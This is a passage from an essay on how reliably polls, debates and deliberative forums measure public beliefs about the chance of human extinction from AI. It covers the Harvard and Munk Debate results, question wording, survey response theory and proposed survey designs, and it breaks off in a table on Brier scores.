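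The 64 people who answered only one poll could still affect the result. Forty of them answered only the first, perhaps because they left early or lost interest. If these 40 had all kept their original views, the mean rise among the 129 people who answered the first poll would have been about 4.4 points, compared with 6.4 among those who answered both. To cancel the rise, the estimates of these 40 would have had to fall by an average of 14 points, which seems unlikely.

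The demand effect is harder to rule out. The organisers told people that they would compare views before and after the event, and the book's title made it clear which way the speaker hoped those views would move. People could still try to be helpful even though their answers were anonymous. But Orne observed that when a researcher's hopes are too obvious, people may lean the other way to try to be honest. Some of the Harvard audience may have done this, in which case the poll would understate the effect of the arguments.

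There was no comparison group either. This matters less for an hour-long event than for a months-long study, because news and other influences have little time to change people's views. Still, nobody can tell how much the answers would have risen if the audience had spent the hour on a different subject, or had heard Soares without the earlier poll.

The survey's two co-authors were both on stage, so they had an interest in the event looking worthwhile. They reported results that did not support the speaker's case, such as the fact that the experts' estimates did not rise, so there is no sign that they suppressed unfavorable findings. Their interest is more likely to have affected choices such as whether to lead with the median or the mean. An abstract that reported a mean rise of 6 points and no change in most people's estimates would have been equally accurate and much less dramatic.

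### The Munk Debate

A public Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 seemed to produce the opposite result. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds.

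The voting system then failed, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. Soon afterwards, von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reported a final result of 61% to 39%. The organisers later put it at 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this as a 3-point swing and a win for the side opposing the motion, while *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* put that side's gain at 4 points. Rounding could explain the one-point difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the rounded percentages, 67% and 64%, differ by only 3.

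A swing is the net change in a side's share of the vote, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) nevertheless announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had done so. In an audience of 1,000, a 3-point swing could mean that 30 people switched one way and nobody the other, or that 230 switched one way and 200 the other, in which case 43% of the audience changed their minds.

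Everyone may also have kept their original view. If 38% of the supporters and 44% of the opponents replied to the email, the final vote would still be 64% to 36% without anyone changing their mind. There is no way to distinguish between these cases without knowing how many people replied, or how each of them had voted the first time.

Swings also tend to favour the side that starts with less support, because it has more people to convert. If each side in Toronto had persuaded 10% of its opponents, the supporters would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3. The result would have been 63.6% to 36.4%, which rounds to the official figures. The "win" is therefore what we would expect if both sides had argued equally well.

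Other debates show the same tendency. *Why Refuse To Debate*, by the economist Robin Hanson, found that the side with less initial support almost always gained in 27 debates from one series. O'Connell's *Winning a Debate* examined 88 debates run by Intelligence Squared, whose polls recorded how individuals moved between the two sides and "undecided". The side proposing the motion began with at least 60% support in seven of these debates and lost six of them. A debater who had won under these rules complained in Econlib (2020) that anyone defending a position nobody holds "cannot lose".

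O'Connell also found six debates in which the declared winner was worse at converting people. In one, on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the side for the motion persuaded 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided, while the side against persuaded 26% and 33%. The side against still gained 10 points and won, because it started with 25% of the audience to the other side's 57% and so had far more people to win over.

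The change in Toronto was small for such a contest. Intelligence Squared US (2022) found that the winning side gained an average of 10.3 points in its debates. The winner is defined as the side that gained more, so this average is bound to be positive. Epstein, in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, treats any margin below 5 points as a tie in the debates he runs in New York, and 14 of the first 60 ended that way. One reason for this threshold is that voters can cheat by first voting against the side they support and then "switching" to it. He counts only people who vote both times, which corrects for differences in turnout but doesn't prevent cheating.

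People continued to dispute online who had won. Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, had expected them to win easily. He thought the true shift might have been larger than the first figures indicated, because a show of hands during the event had looked close to a tie. Some readers replied that the change was too small to mean much and that nearly two-thirds of voters still supported the motion.

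The vote both sides were arguing over did not measure probability. Tegmark thought a risk above 10% was high enough for concern, so a listener who accepted that standard could lower her estimate from 60% to 15% without changing her vote. Another might go from 11% to 9% and count as switching sides.

Numbers from live events can also be misreported. After a 2018 Munk Debate between Steve Bannon and David Frum, the organisers announced that support for Bannon's side had reached 57%. According to HuffPost Canada (2018), an operator had shown the wrong slide, which gave the share of people who were open to changing their minds. Support for Bannon's side was actually 28%, almost the same as before the debate. Von Wendt's account of the AI debate at first listed 10–50% as Bengio's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe. Bengio replied that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from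 a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### One argument at a time

In 2024 researchers ran something closer to a controlled test, without a stage or a speaker. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

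In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 points. If the poll had exactly 500 participants, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. This is much weaker evidence of persuasion than Harvard's 29 against 6.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, presenting it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates but third for how compelling people found it, perhaps because they judged it as an argument about music. Overall, though, the control's results were similar to those of the real arguments, so some of the changes in estimates probably came from asking people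 twice or from random variation.

An earlier round had produced the opposite of what the researchers expected. Of 40 people, 7 raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 did not change them, although many called the argument fairly compelling. Each argument in that round came with a list of counterarguments, and when the researchers removed the lists, estimates rose overall. They concluded that the counterarguments had probably caused the fall. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign people to read an argument with or without counterarguments.

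People can sensibly lower their estimates after reading both sides, for example if they had assumed the case for danger was very strong and then found obvious objections to it. Estimates rose at Harvard, where the audience also heard objections. One difference is that Soares could answer them, whereas the AI Impacts participants read the counterarguments last. A reader of the AI Impacts results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, but conceded that this might reverse the direction of the change again.

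The least effective argument was that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on extinction. Participants' median starting estimate was 11% and their mean was 24%, so for many of them the 5% figure was a reason to lower their estimate. A speaker who quotes 5% to alarm an audience may reassure it instead.

People who answered with buttons gave lower estimates than slider users even before they read an argument, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, possibly only because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. If so, some of them gave a different number without changing their minds.

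AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. Many individual answers made little sense. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%, and commented that most people expect AI to turn out well. The researchers found such combinations especially hard to understand if they treated the probability changes as meaningful rather than noise. The average rise of 1.3 points therefore suggests that a short argument has little effect, but it is not a reliable measurement of the effect's size.

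### From an audience to the public

Hearing the arguments properly might raise the public's estimates by less than the 12-point average rise among the Harvard newcomers, even though most Americans are presumably newcomers too. The 15 people in that group had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newcomers who would never attend such an event may find its arguments less persuasive, or may distrust the speaker. The AI Impacts participants were less selected in this way and barely changed their estimates, though they read only a short text.

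The audience was unusually concerned about AI even before Soares spoke. In the first poll, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% in a 2023 national poll of voters and about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Opinion may have changed since those surveys, but the undergraduates' answers suggest that the Harvard audience was not representative even of Harvard. Only 4 of the 89 people were undergraduates, and 13 were retired.

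The poll taken after the event is even less representative of public opinion than the one taken before, because its respondents chose to attend and then spent an hour hearing the arguments. Weighting the audience to match the country's age and education would not help, because neither poll includes people who stayed at home.

The polls are more useful to the people who ran them. A speaker can learn something about whether newcomers followed the argument from the fact that 9 of 15 moved up and none moved down. An organiser can report that, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded, a third of the matched audience chose a higher range after the event and 7% chose a lower one. That gives more detail than "the audience put the risk at 70%", but it still describes only 89 people in one room.

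## Whether the numbers are considered beliefs

A pollster can define the event precisely, hide other people's answers and avoid anchors, and still not know whether respondents believe the numbers they give. Someone who says there is a 15% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century may have settled on that figure long ago, may have arrived at it in ten seconds after remembering a film and a headline, or may have no view at all and have typed a number to reach the next page. Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these is most common, though mainly for questions about politics.

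### Held, constructed and absent attitudes

In the traditional view, people already hold attitudes and surveys measure them with some error. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most attitudes are stable and that ambiguous questions make them look erratic. If so, averaging answers to several questions on one subject should cancel some of the error. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tried this with 475 Americans who were asked about four economic issues in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between the two years averaged 0.43 for a single question and rose to 0.61 for all four combined. They add that this doesn't prove the questions were at fault, because averaging reduces random variation whatever its source.

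Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people answer a pollster's question by averaging whichever of their partly conflicting ideas come to mind, because they have no ready-made opinion on that exact question. In 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans twice, six months apart, about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

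A 1987 study recorded what people were thinking as they answered. In May, one teacher emphatically favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Zaller and Feldman think a person can give two strongly felt, contradictory answers like these without their underlying mix of ideas changing. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, about three-quarters showed some sign of conflicting views.

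Slovic similarly concludes in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets. The safer one had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one.

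Philip Converse gave the most pessimistic account. He studied repeated interviews with the same Americans between 1956 and 1960, and concluded in 1964 that many had no meaningful opinion even on prominent issues and picked an answer almost at random to oblige the interviewer. George Bishop and colleagues later asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but only around one in ten did when the interviewer first offered them the chance to say they had none.

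*Fictitious issues revisited* reports that a significant minority of the British public also gave opinions on policies that did not exist. People who said they were interested in politics did this more often, but people who knew more about politics did it less. The study also found that respondents guessed what the policy was likely to be about and then judged their guess, so their answers weren't random. Hill (2001), who extended Converse's model to allow for real changes of mind, likewise rejected the idea that people with unstable opinions answer at random. Opinions on imaginary laws are therefore better evidence that people construct answers than that they choose them at random.

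Polls about AI probably draw three kinds of respondent. Some have read several books on the subject and may report a figure they have defended before. Others have no estimate and type 50% to mean "no idea". Most people are likely somewhere in between, with a few relevant ideas but no number in mind.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about the public's estimates could argue as follows:

1. A considered belief is stable across equivalent questions, coherent with the person's other judgments, and visible in their priorities and actions.
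2. The public's estimates of extinction from AI fail these tests.
3. Therefore, these estimates are not considered beliefs.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first may set a standard that ordinary opinions don't meet either.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, separated by a few similar questions. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer. They had learned nothing relevant in between, and they don't seem to have noticed the repetition. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

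If a person gives their preferred answer with probability *p* each time they are asked, the chance that two of their answers differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). People who answered by flipping a coin would change their answer half the time. A 23% rate of change would result if everyone gave their preferred answer about 87% of the time.

Jenke and King also tried telling people what to prefer. Respondents read that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, then voted for four offices. Choosing A every time gave them the best chance of being right, but 45% didn't. Neither better question wording nor putting the same priming question before both versions noticeably reduced the instability. The priming question should have helped if people changed their answers because different ideas had come to mind. Jenke and King conclude that people have real preferences, but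 that some randomness is intrinsic to human decisions.

Freeder and colleagues attribute unstable survey answers to the opinions themselves. Among people who knew where both presidential candidates stood on all four economic issues, answers in 1972 and 1976 had a correlation of 0.88. Among those who placed the candidates wrongly on all four, the correlation was only 0.36, even after averaging. General political knowledge made much less difference. They estimate that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Estimates of the probability of extinction are probably even less stable, because few voters could say which party takes the danger more seriously, so few have a party position to adopt.

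A person who gives a different answer next week may still have a considered belief. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for estimates as "1 in X" after a list of rare events, the median estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Random switching can't explain that fall, because it would raise some people's answers and lower others'. The sceptic can therefore weaken the first premise to require only that questions about the same event produce similar answers on average, and the public's numbers still don't meet that requirement.

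Random answers can also distort a total. If 5% of people expected extinction and everyone gave the wrong answer 13% of the time, about 17% would say yes in a yes/no poll (0.05 × 87% + 0.95 × 13%). The true rate of wrong answers may be lower, since people who find the idea absurd would rarely say yes by accident.

### Coherence among gamblers and experts

The public's answers also fail the coherence test. When YouGov asked about five causes of extinction, the shares of people who called each one a likely cause added up to 237%. But people can be incoherent about things they care about and understand. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the casino result, but the inconsistency persisted after they tested for 13 possible flaws. Other economists eliminated it in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, a kind of training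 that nobody gets in estimating the chance of human extinction.

Slovic's explanation for the casino result may apply to polls as well. An answer format draws attention to whatever matches it, so people who set a price in dollars give more weight to the dollars they could win. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of inconsistency fell from 41% to 24%. In a poll, a question about concern may draw attention to how terrible extinction would be, and a question about probability to any numbers the respondent has just seen. Two conflicting answers could then come from the same mixed feelings about AI.

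A strict coherence test would also exclude some experts. AI researchers gave a higher median estimate when the question added the condition that humans lose control, though most of them had presumably thought more about AI than the public has. Incoherence is a good reason not to take a percentage literally, but it doesn't show that the person has no view.

### Priorities

The sceptic's best evidence about priorities comes from a poll of registered voters that The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Overall, 25% of voters called extinction likely without naming AI as a top issue.

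These figures imply that about 2% of voters both called extinction likely and made AI a top issue. AI was therefore a top issue for roughly 7% (2/27) of those who called extinction likely and about 5% (4/73) of everyone else. Rounding makes both percentages uncertain, but expecting extinction apparently had little effect on whether a voter made AI a priority.

The poll's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care", because a voter who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and health care, would count as not caring. The result also depends on what AI is ranked against. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who chose up to two priorities within AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of all choices, compared with 36% for privacy and personal data.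 Since 68% of respondents chose privacy, about 40% must have chosen preventing dangerous AI. Many people may therefore consider loss of control one of the most important problems with AI but not rank AI among the most important issues overall.

### What people name without a prompt

An open question can show whether people think of AI without being prompted. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (short for existential risk) reports surveys in which Americans listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026.

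With 300 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 points between the last two. The 10-point rise is therefore probably real, at least among the kind of people who take paid surveys on Prolific, the website used. The organisation also thinks awareness is rising faster than before, but calls this more speculative. It attributes the latest rise partly to rapid progress in AI and a summer of news about AI systems misbehaving.

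Even 34% is well below most totals from questions that mention AI. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, and two months later only 24% named it unprompted. But the questions measure different things. A person who thinks AI is quite likely to cause extinction, but less likely than nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, would leave it off a list of three. Another person might put it third while thinking the chance of it causing extinction is one in a million.

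Two British surveys allow a closer comparison. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults the open question in summer 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. In 2023, YouGov let people in Britain choose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list | Chosen from YouGov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
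| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

Most people in the open survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average. That should have made the percentages on YouGov's list lower, as they were for climate change, pandemics and asteroids. Nuclear war is an exception, perhaps because Elsey and Moss counted people who wrote only "war" separately. The percentage for AI was almost twice as high on YouGov's list, even though respondents there chose fewer causes.

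Elsey and Moss suggest two possible reasons why people choose AI from a pollster's list but don't name it when asked an open question. They may not think of AI themselves but find it plausible once someone mentions it, which fits the idea that they construct their answers. Or they may think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly, in which case the open question misses a belief they already hold. Seeing AI on the list would reassure them that it was an acceptable answer.

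Open questions avoid anchors and leading statements, and they don't let people agree that something is a danger when they have never heard of it. But they miss dangers that people would take seriously if they thought of them. The limit of three causes also means that naming one leaves less room for others. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. Elsey and Moss could not explain this, but they point out that these voters named climate change much less often, which may have left room for another answer.

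The Existential Risk Observatory also asked people for probabilities and found that many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk. This is some of the most direct evidence that people can state a probability without believing it, although the organisation describes the finding only briefly and gives no figures.

### Believing without acting

People can believe in a danger and do nothing about it because they feel powerless. A woman who expects a major earthquake in her city may still name rent and schools as her top issues, since no politician can prevent earthquakes. Voters may feel powerless about AI too if they think a few companies and governments will decide what happens.

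Many other considered beliefs have little effect on what people do. Nearly everyone knows they will die, yet many adults have no will. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction to their own lives. In their message test, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This fits both their explanation and the sceptic's view that few people believe in the danger of extinction.

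A belief may also become important only when the danger seems close. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI to the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022. Voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but did not oppose a ban in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor-in-chief, thinks public opinion on AI is still forming and nothing about it is stable. If she is right, many of the 27% may be starting to form a belief rather than holding a dormant one.

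These replies make inaction weak evidence about any one person, but it can still be informative about a group. Suppose 20% of people with a considered belief that extinction is likely would make AI a top issue, compared with 5% of people who gave that answer without much thought. Among respondents who called extinction likely, about 7% made AI a top issue, so only about 13% of those respondents would have a considered belief. If fear and powerlessness are so common that only 10% of people with a considered belief would make AI a top issue, that 13% rises to 40%. The sceptic's conclusion therefore depends on how often sincere belief leads to action, which the poll did not measure.

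Support for regulation is another possible sign that someone expects extinction, but not a reliable one. The Existential Risk Observatory reports that people who name AI as an extinction risk often favour far-reaching measures such as a government-imposed pause. But some people who don't name AI also favour such measures, perhaps because they worry about jobs or privacy.

A belief can also be sincere without being precise. Someone may think that the chance of extinction is small but too large to ignore, meaning anything from about 0.1% to 10%. They could answer 5% on one form and 1 in 1,000 on another without contradicting themselves. This can explain the modest differences between polls, but not the gap between 2% and 1 in 30 million, because someone whose belief was vague enough to allow both would have almost no view on the size of the risk.

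### After information and discussion

Finally, a considered belief responds to reasons. Deliberative polls test this by surveying a representative sample, giving participants briefing materials, small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then surveying them again. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, calls the result the public's "considered judgment", meaning what people would think if they had a better opportunity to consider the issue.

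Some evidence suggests that such discussions do more than make people conform. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups tended to move towards the views that members had supported during discussion. Conformity could explain that, but the relationship was stronger when members had justified their statements well, as we would expect if people respond to reasons. It was not stronger when their arguments were new.

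Organisers have held several deliberations on AI since 2025, but mainly about how to use and govern it. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care.

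A month later, 503 people in the United States and India considered AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to those riskier uses with safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. A single percentage can't express conditional judgments like these.

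The Swiss citizens' assembly came closer to the question of control. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 81% for malicious uses such as hacking and 59% for job losses. In November 2025, 40 people spent four days learning about AI and drafting 20 proposals, which they grouped under the role of the state, education, work, traceability and responsible practices, with no separate heading for loss of control. But in their opening message, they summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own.

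Participants evidently still feared uncontrollable AI after four days of discussion, but mainly as a general principle. They may have decided that other problems were more urgent, or that Swiss politicians could do more about them. They were also volunteers. Only about 10% of the 7,000 people invited answered the survey, and about a quarter of those were willing to attend. The organisers used a weighted draw to balance education, age and politics, but could not correct for an unusual willingness to spend two weekends discussing AI.

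Critics of such events object that the organisers choose the information. This matters greatly for AI because different information has moved people in opposite directions. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a controlled experiment in which people became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific uses. Arnesen, Tai and Serban also say in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier deliberative polls have made people more optimistic about AI. At Harvard, however, an hour on the argument that AI could cause human extinction raised people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. All these groups may have responded sensibly to what they heard, so none of the results shows what people would think after hearing everything relevant.

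Commercial interests make the objection more serious. The forum on AI agents involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, some of which sell or build the technology under discussion. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, which protects against misleading claims. They could do less about the choice of topic, and a discussion of which tasks to give AI agents presupposes that companies will build them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the related criticism that participants in deliberative polls choose from a restricted set of options that others have defined. It also points out that the result represents what a better-informed public might want, not what the public wants now.

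Balance would be especially hard to achieve on extinction, because giving equal time to a specialist who says 10% and a superforecaster who says 0.4% would itself suggest that the two views are equally credible. Researchers could test the organisers' influence by having two teams with opposing views write separate briefings and randomly assigning participants to them. If the groups' estimates moved closer together after they had questioned the same experts, that would suggest people were responding to shared reasons. If the estimates stayed far apart, the briefings would have largely determined the result.

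### What may survive

The way people rank their concerns changes least when the question changes. In the British surveys, AI ranked well below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics whether people wrote their own answers or chose from a list, even though its share nearly doubled with the list. Anchors have also changed people's estimates of risks much more than their rankings. A ranking can still depend on which dangers the pollster includes and whether the question is about likelihood or concern.

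Trends within one fixed wording are also informative. If a question exaggerates belief by about the same amount each year, the exaggeration won't explain a rise. The Existential Risk Observatory, which doesn't consider its 34% very meaningful in itself, says that trends in its open question and its probability question have usually been similar. But the influences on people's answers can change even if the wording doesn't. News coverage may make AI come to mind more easily, and a widely quoted p(doom) may anchor answers in every later poll. If more people name AI in the open question, more people are thinking of it as a cause of extinction, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone considers extinction from AI more likely than before.

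Differently worded polls show that more Americans view AI as a whole negatively than positively, so the general direction of opinion is also well supported.

The surveys do not support a single point estimate of what the public believes. American surveys have produced medians from 1 in 30 million to 15% for human extinction from AI by 2100, a range too wide for differences in samples and dates to explain. There is no record of extinctions caused by AI to check the medians against, and people's priorities and actions do not show which median is closest to what they believe.

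## Ways to ask more honestly

Better surveys need honesty from both respondents and risk communicators. Respondents have to report what they think, even when that is "I have no idea". Risk communicators have to ask without steering people towards an answer and describe the results without overstating them. Even if all 400 viewers in the livestream example typed exactly what they thought at that moment, announcing that people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 54% would still be misleading.

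Every remedy has a cost, and researchers have tested few of them on questions about AI.

### Options for people with no view

A "don't know" option saves respondents from inventing a number, and it shows how many people had no estimate. Far fewer Americans gave an opinion on the fictitious Public Affairs Act when they had this option. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, recommends letting people skip difficult questions or say they don't know. In its guide to best practice, AAPOR (2022) warns that people who have to answer are more likely to abandon the survey.

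A pollster asking about AI could also offer the answer "I've never thought about it". A single "don't know" total wouldn't distinguish people who have read the arguments and can't decide from people who are meeting the question for the first time.

People with a vague but real view may choose "don't know" because it is the quickest answer. The pollster can then ask everyone who says "don't know" for a best guess and report those guesses separately. Suppose 400 of 1,000 respondents say they don't know, and the median estimate of the other 600 is 5%. The pollster could accurately report that 60% of respondents gave an estimate and that at least half of those said 5% or less, but not that the typical person says 5%.

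### Two sides and several wordings

Acquiescence is less of a problem when there is no statement to agree with. A pollster can instead ask, "Some people think AI is likely to cause human extinction this century. Others think it is unlikely to. Which is closer to your own view?" The answer options need balance too. In its advice on wording, AAPOR gives "all the time, most of the time, never" as an example of an unbalanced list.

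A two-sided question takes longer to read, and some people will pick whichever side comes first, so half the sample should see the sides in reverse order. Giving both views equal space may also suggest that experts are evenly divided. Pollsters who need to keep an old agree/disagree question to track a trend can instead add a reversed version of it and correct for respondents' tendency to agree.

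When several wordings are defensible, the pollster can assign them at random and publish all the results. Suppose 1,200 people each see one of four versions, and estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error on each group's average is about 2.8 points, twice the 1.4 points for a single version shown to everyone. This loss of precision is small compared with how far a change of format can move the answers. The pollster might then report, "Average estimates ranged from 4% to 19%, depending on how we asked." The pollster should choose the versions in advance, because a campaigner could otherwise drop the least alarming one.

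### Formats for very small chances

People who think extinction is very unlikely need a way to distinguish 1% from one in a million. A magnified scale lets them do this by adding an enlarged section for chances below 1% to a line that runs from 0% to 100%. Health researchers developed it because people tended to overestimate the chances of rare illnesses on ordinary scales. In a Dutch national survey about health risks, answers of exactly 50% were less common on a magnified scale than in a text box. An ordinary line also reduced those answers, so a visible scale may be enough to deal with the spike at 50%.

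Respondents can also say whether extinction is more or less likely than a familiar risk, such as death by lightning. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris planned to test this approach, which psychologists already use to measure sensations. A reader of their post suggested having people first choose from a series of ranges (1 in 10 to 1 in 100, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then narrow down their answer.

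People probably find it easier to make comparisons than to come up with a number, but the comparisons can act as anchors, as in the wheel experiment. Asking first whether the probability is above or below 1% would have the same problem. The pollster can measure this effect by starting half the respondents at 1 in 10 and the other half at 1 in 100,000. If their median estimates end up at 3% and 1 in 50,000, the starting point has largely determined the answers and the format has failed.

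For chances below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests expected frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, because percentages would need decimals. It also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a higher chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger. Using 10,000 as the denominator throughout avoids that mistake.

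Researchers should first test a new format on events whose probabilities they already know. Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, compared five formats this way, including rating scales, a visual line and numbers. Success on such a test wouldn't guarantee good answers about extinction, but if people using a format can't distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000 for these events, they are unlikely to do so for extinction.

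### Checking answers against each other

Researchers can test whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, even without a true answer to compare them with. For example, the chance of extinction from AI can't exceed the chance of extinction from all causes, and the chance within ten years can't exceed the chance within fifty.

Suppose a survey respondent puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and from any cause at 4%. These figures conflict, because extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI. The survey software can show her both figures and ask whether she wants to change either, or a statistician can later adjust them to the nearest consistent pair. If "nearest" means the smallest total of squared changes, both figures become 7%. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), such adjustments can make probability judgments more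 accurate. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, cites evidence that a group's combined estimate can improve when people whose answers are more coherent get more weight.

Researchers could establish those gains only on questions with known answers. For extinction, nobody can check whether 7% is better than 10% or 4%, so asking her which number she meant is safer. She may have mistyped, or thought "any cause" meant any cause other than AI. The software should also keep her original answers, because the prompt may push her towards one of the two numbers.

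A person who types 50% for every question passes both coherence checks. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes two further standards for when the truth is unavailable, consistency (giving similar answers about similar things) and discrimination (giving different answers about different things). Someone who answers 50% for extinction from AI within fifty years, extinction from AI within ten years and extinction from an asteroid next week fails to discriminate. The checks require extra questions, which lengthen the survey, so a pollster might give them to a random quarter of the sample.

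### Asking again, and asking why

Asking people the same question again some weeks later shows whether an estimate was more than a momentary impression. The wording must stay the same, as AAPOR's guide advises for any trend: "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure." Changes are best reported as ratios, because a move from 0.1% to 3% is only 2.9 points but a thirtyfold increase. The pollster might report the share of people whose second answer was within a factor of three of their first.

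A second survey costs money, and some people won't take it. Those who do are probably more interested in the subject, and their answers may be more stable than the public's. A major news story between the surveys could also give people good reasons to change beliefs they had thought through.

Question format can affect how stable people's forecasting skill looks. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates in a series of surveys. When people gave probabilities for fixed ranges, their accuracy in the first and fifth surveys had a correlation of only 0.26. The correlation was 0.58 when they gave values for fixed probabilities, such as the exchange rate they thought the actual rate had a 5% chance of falling below. But some people misunderstood the second format and gave values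 in reverse order. It also suits quantities rather than events that may never happen, so it can't replace a question about the chance of extinction.

Asking people for the reason behind their estimate can reveal that they misread the question. Someone who explains a 60% estimate by writing that robots will take everyone's job has probably answered a different question. The request should come after they give the estimate, because thinking of reasons first could change it. Reading thousands of explanations takes time, though, and people may invent a reason after the fact. A pollster can find many misreadings with less work by interviewing a few people before the survey about how they understood the question and reached their answers. AAPOR also recommends such interviews.

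### Paying for accuracy

Forecasting contests reward people for reporting what they believe, often with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose Tom thinks there is a 20% chance of rain tomorrow. The last column of the table gives the average score he should expect.

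| Tom's forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

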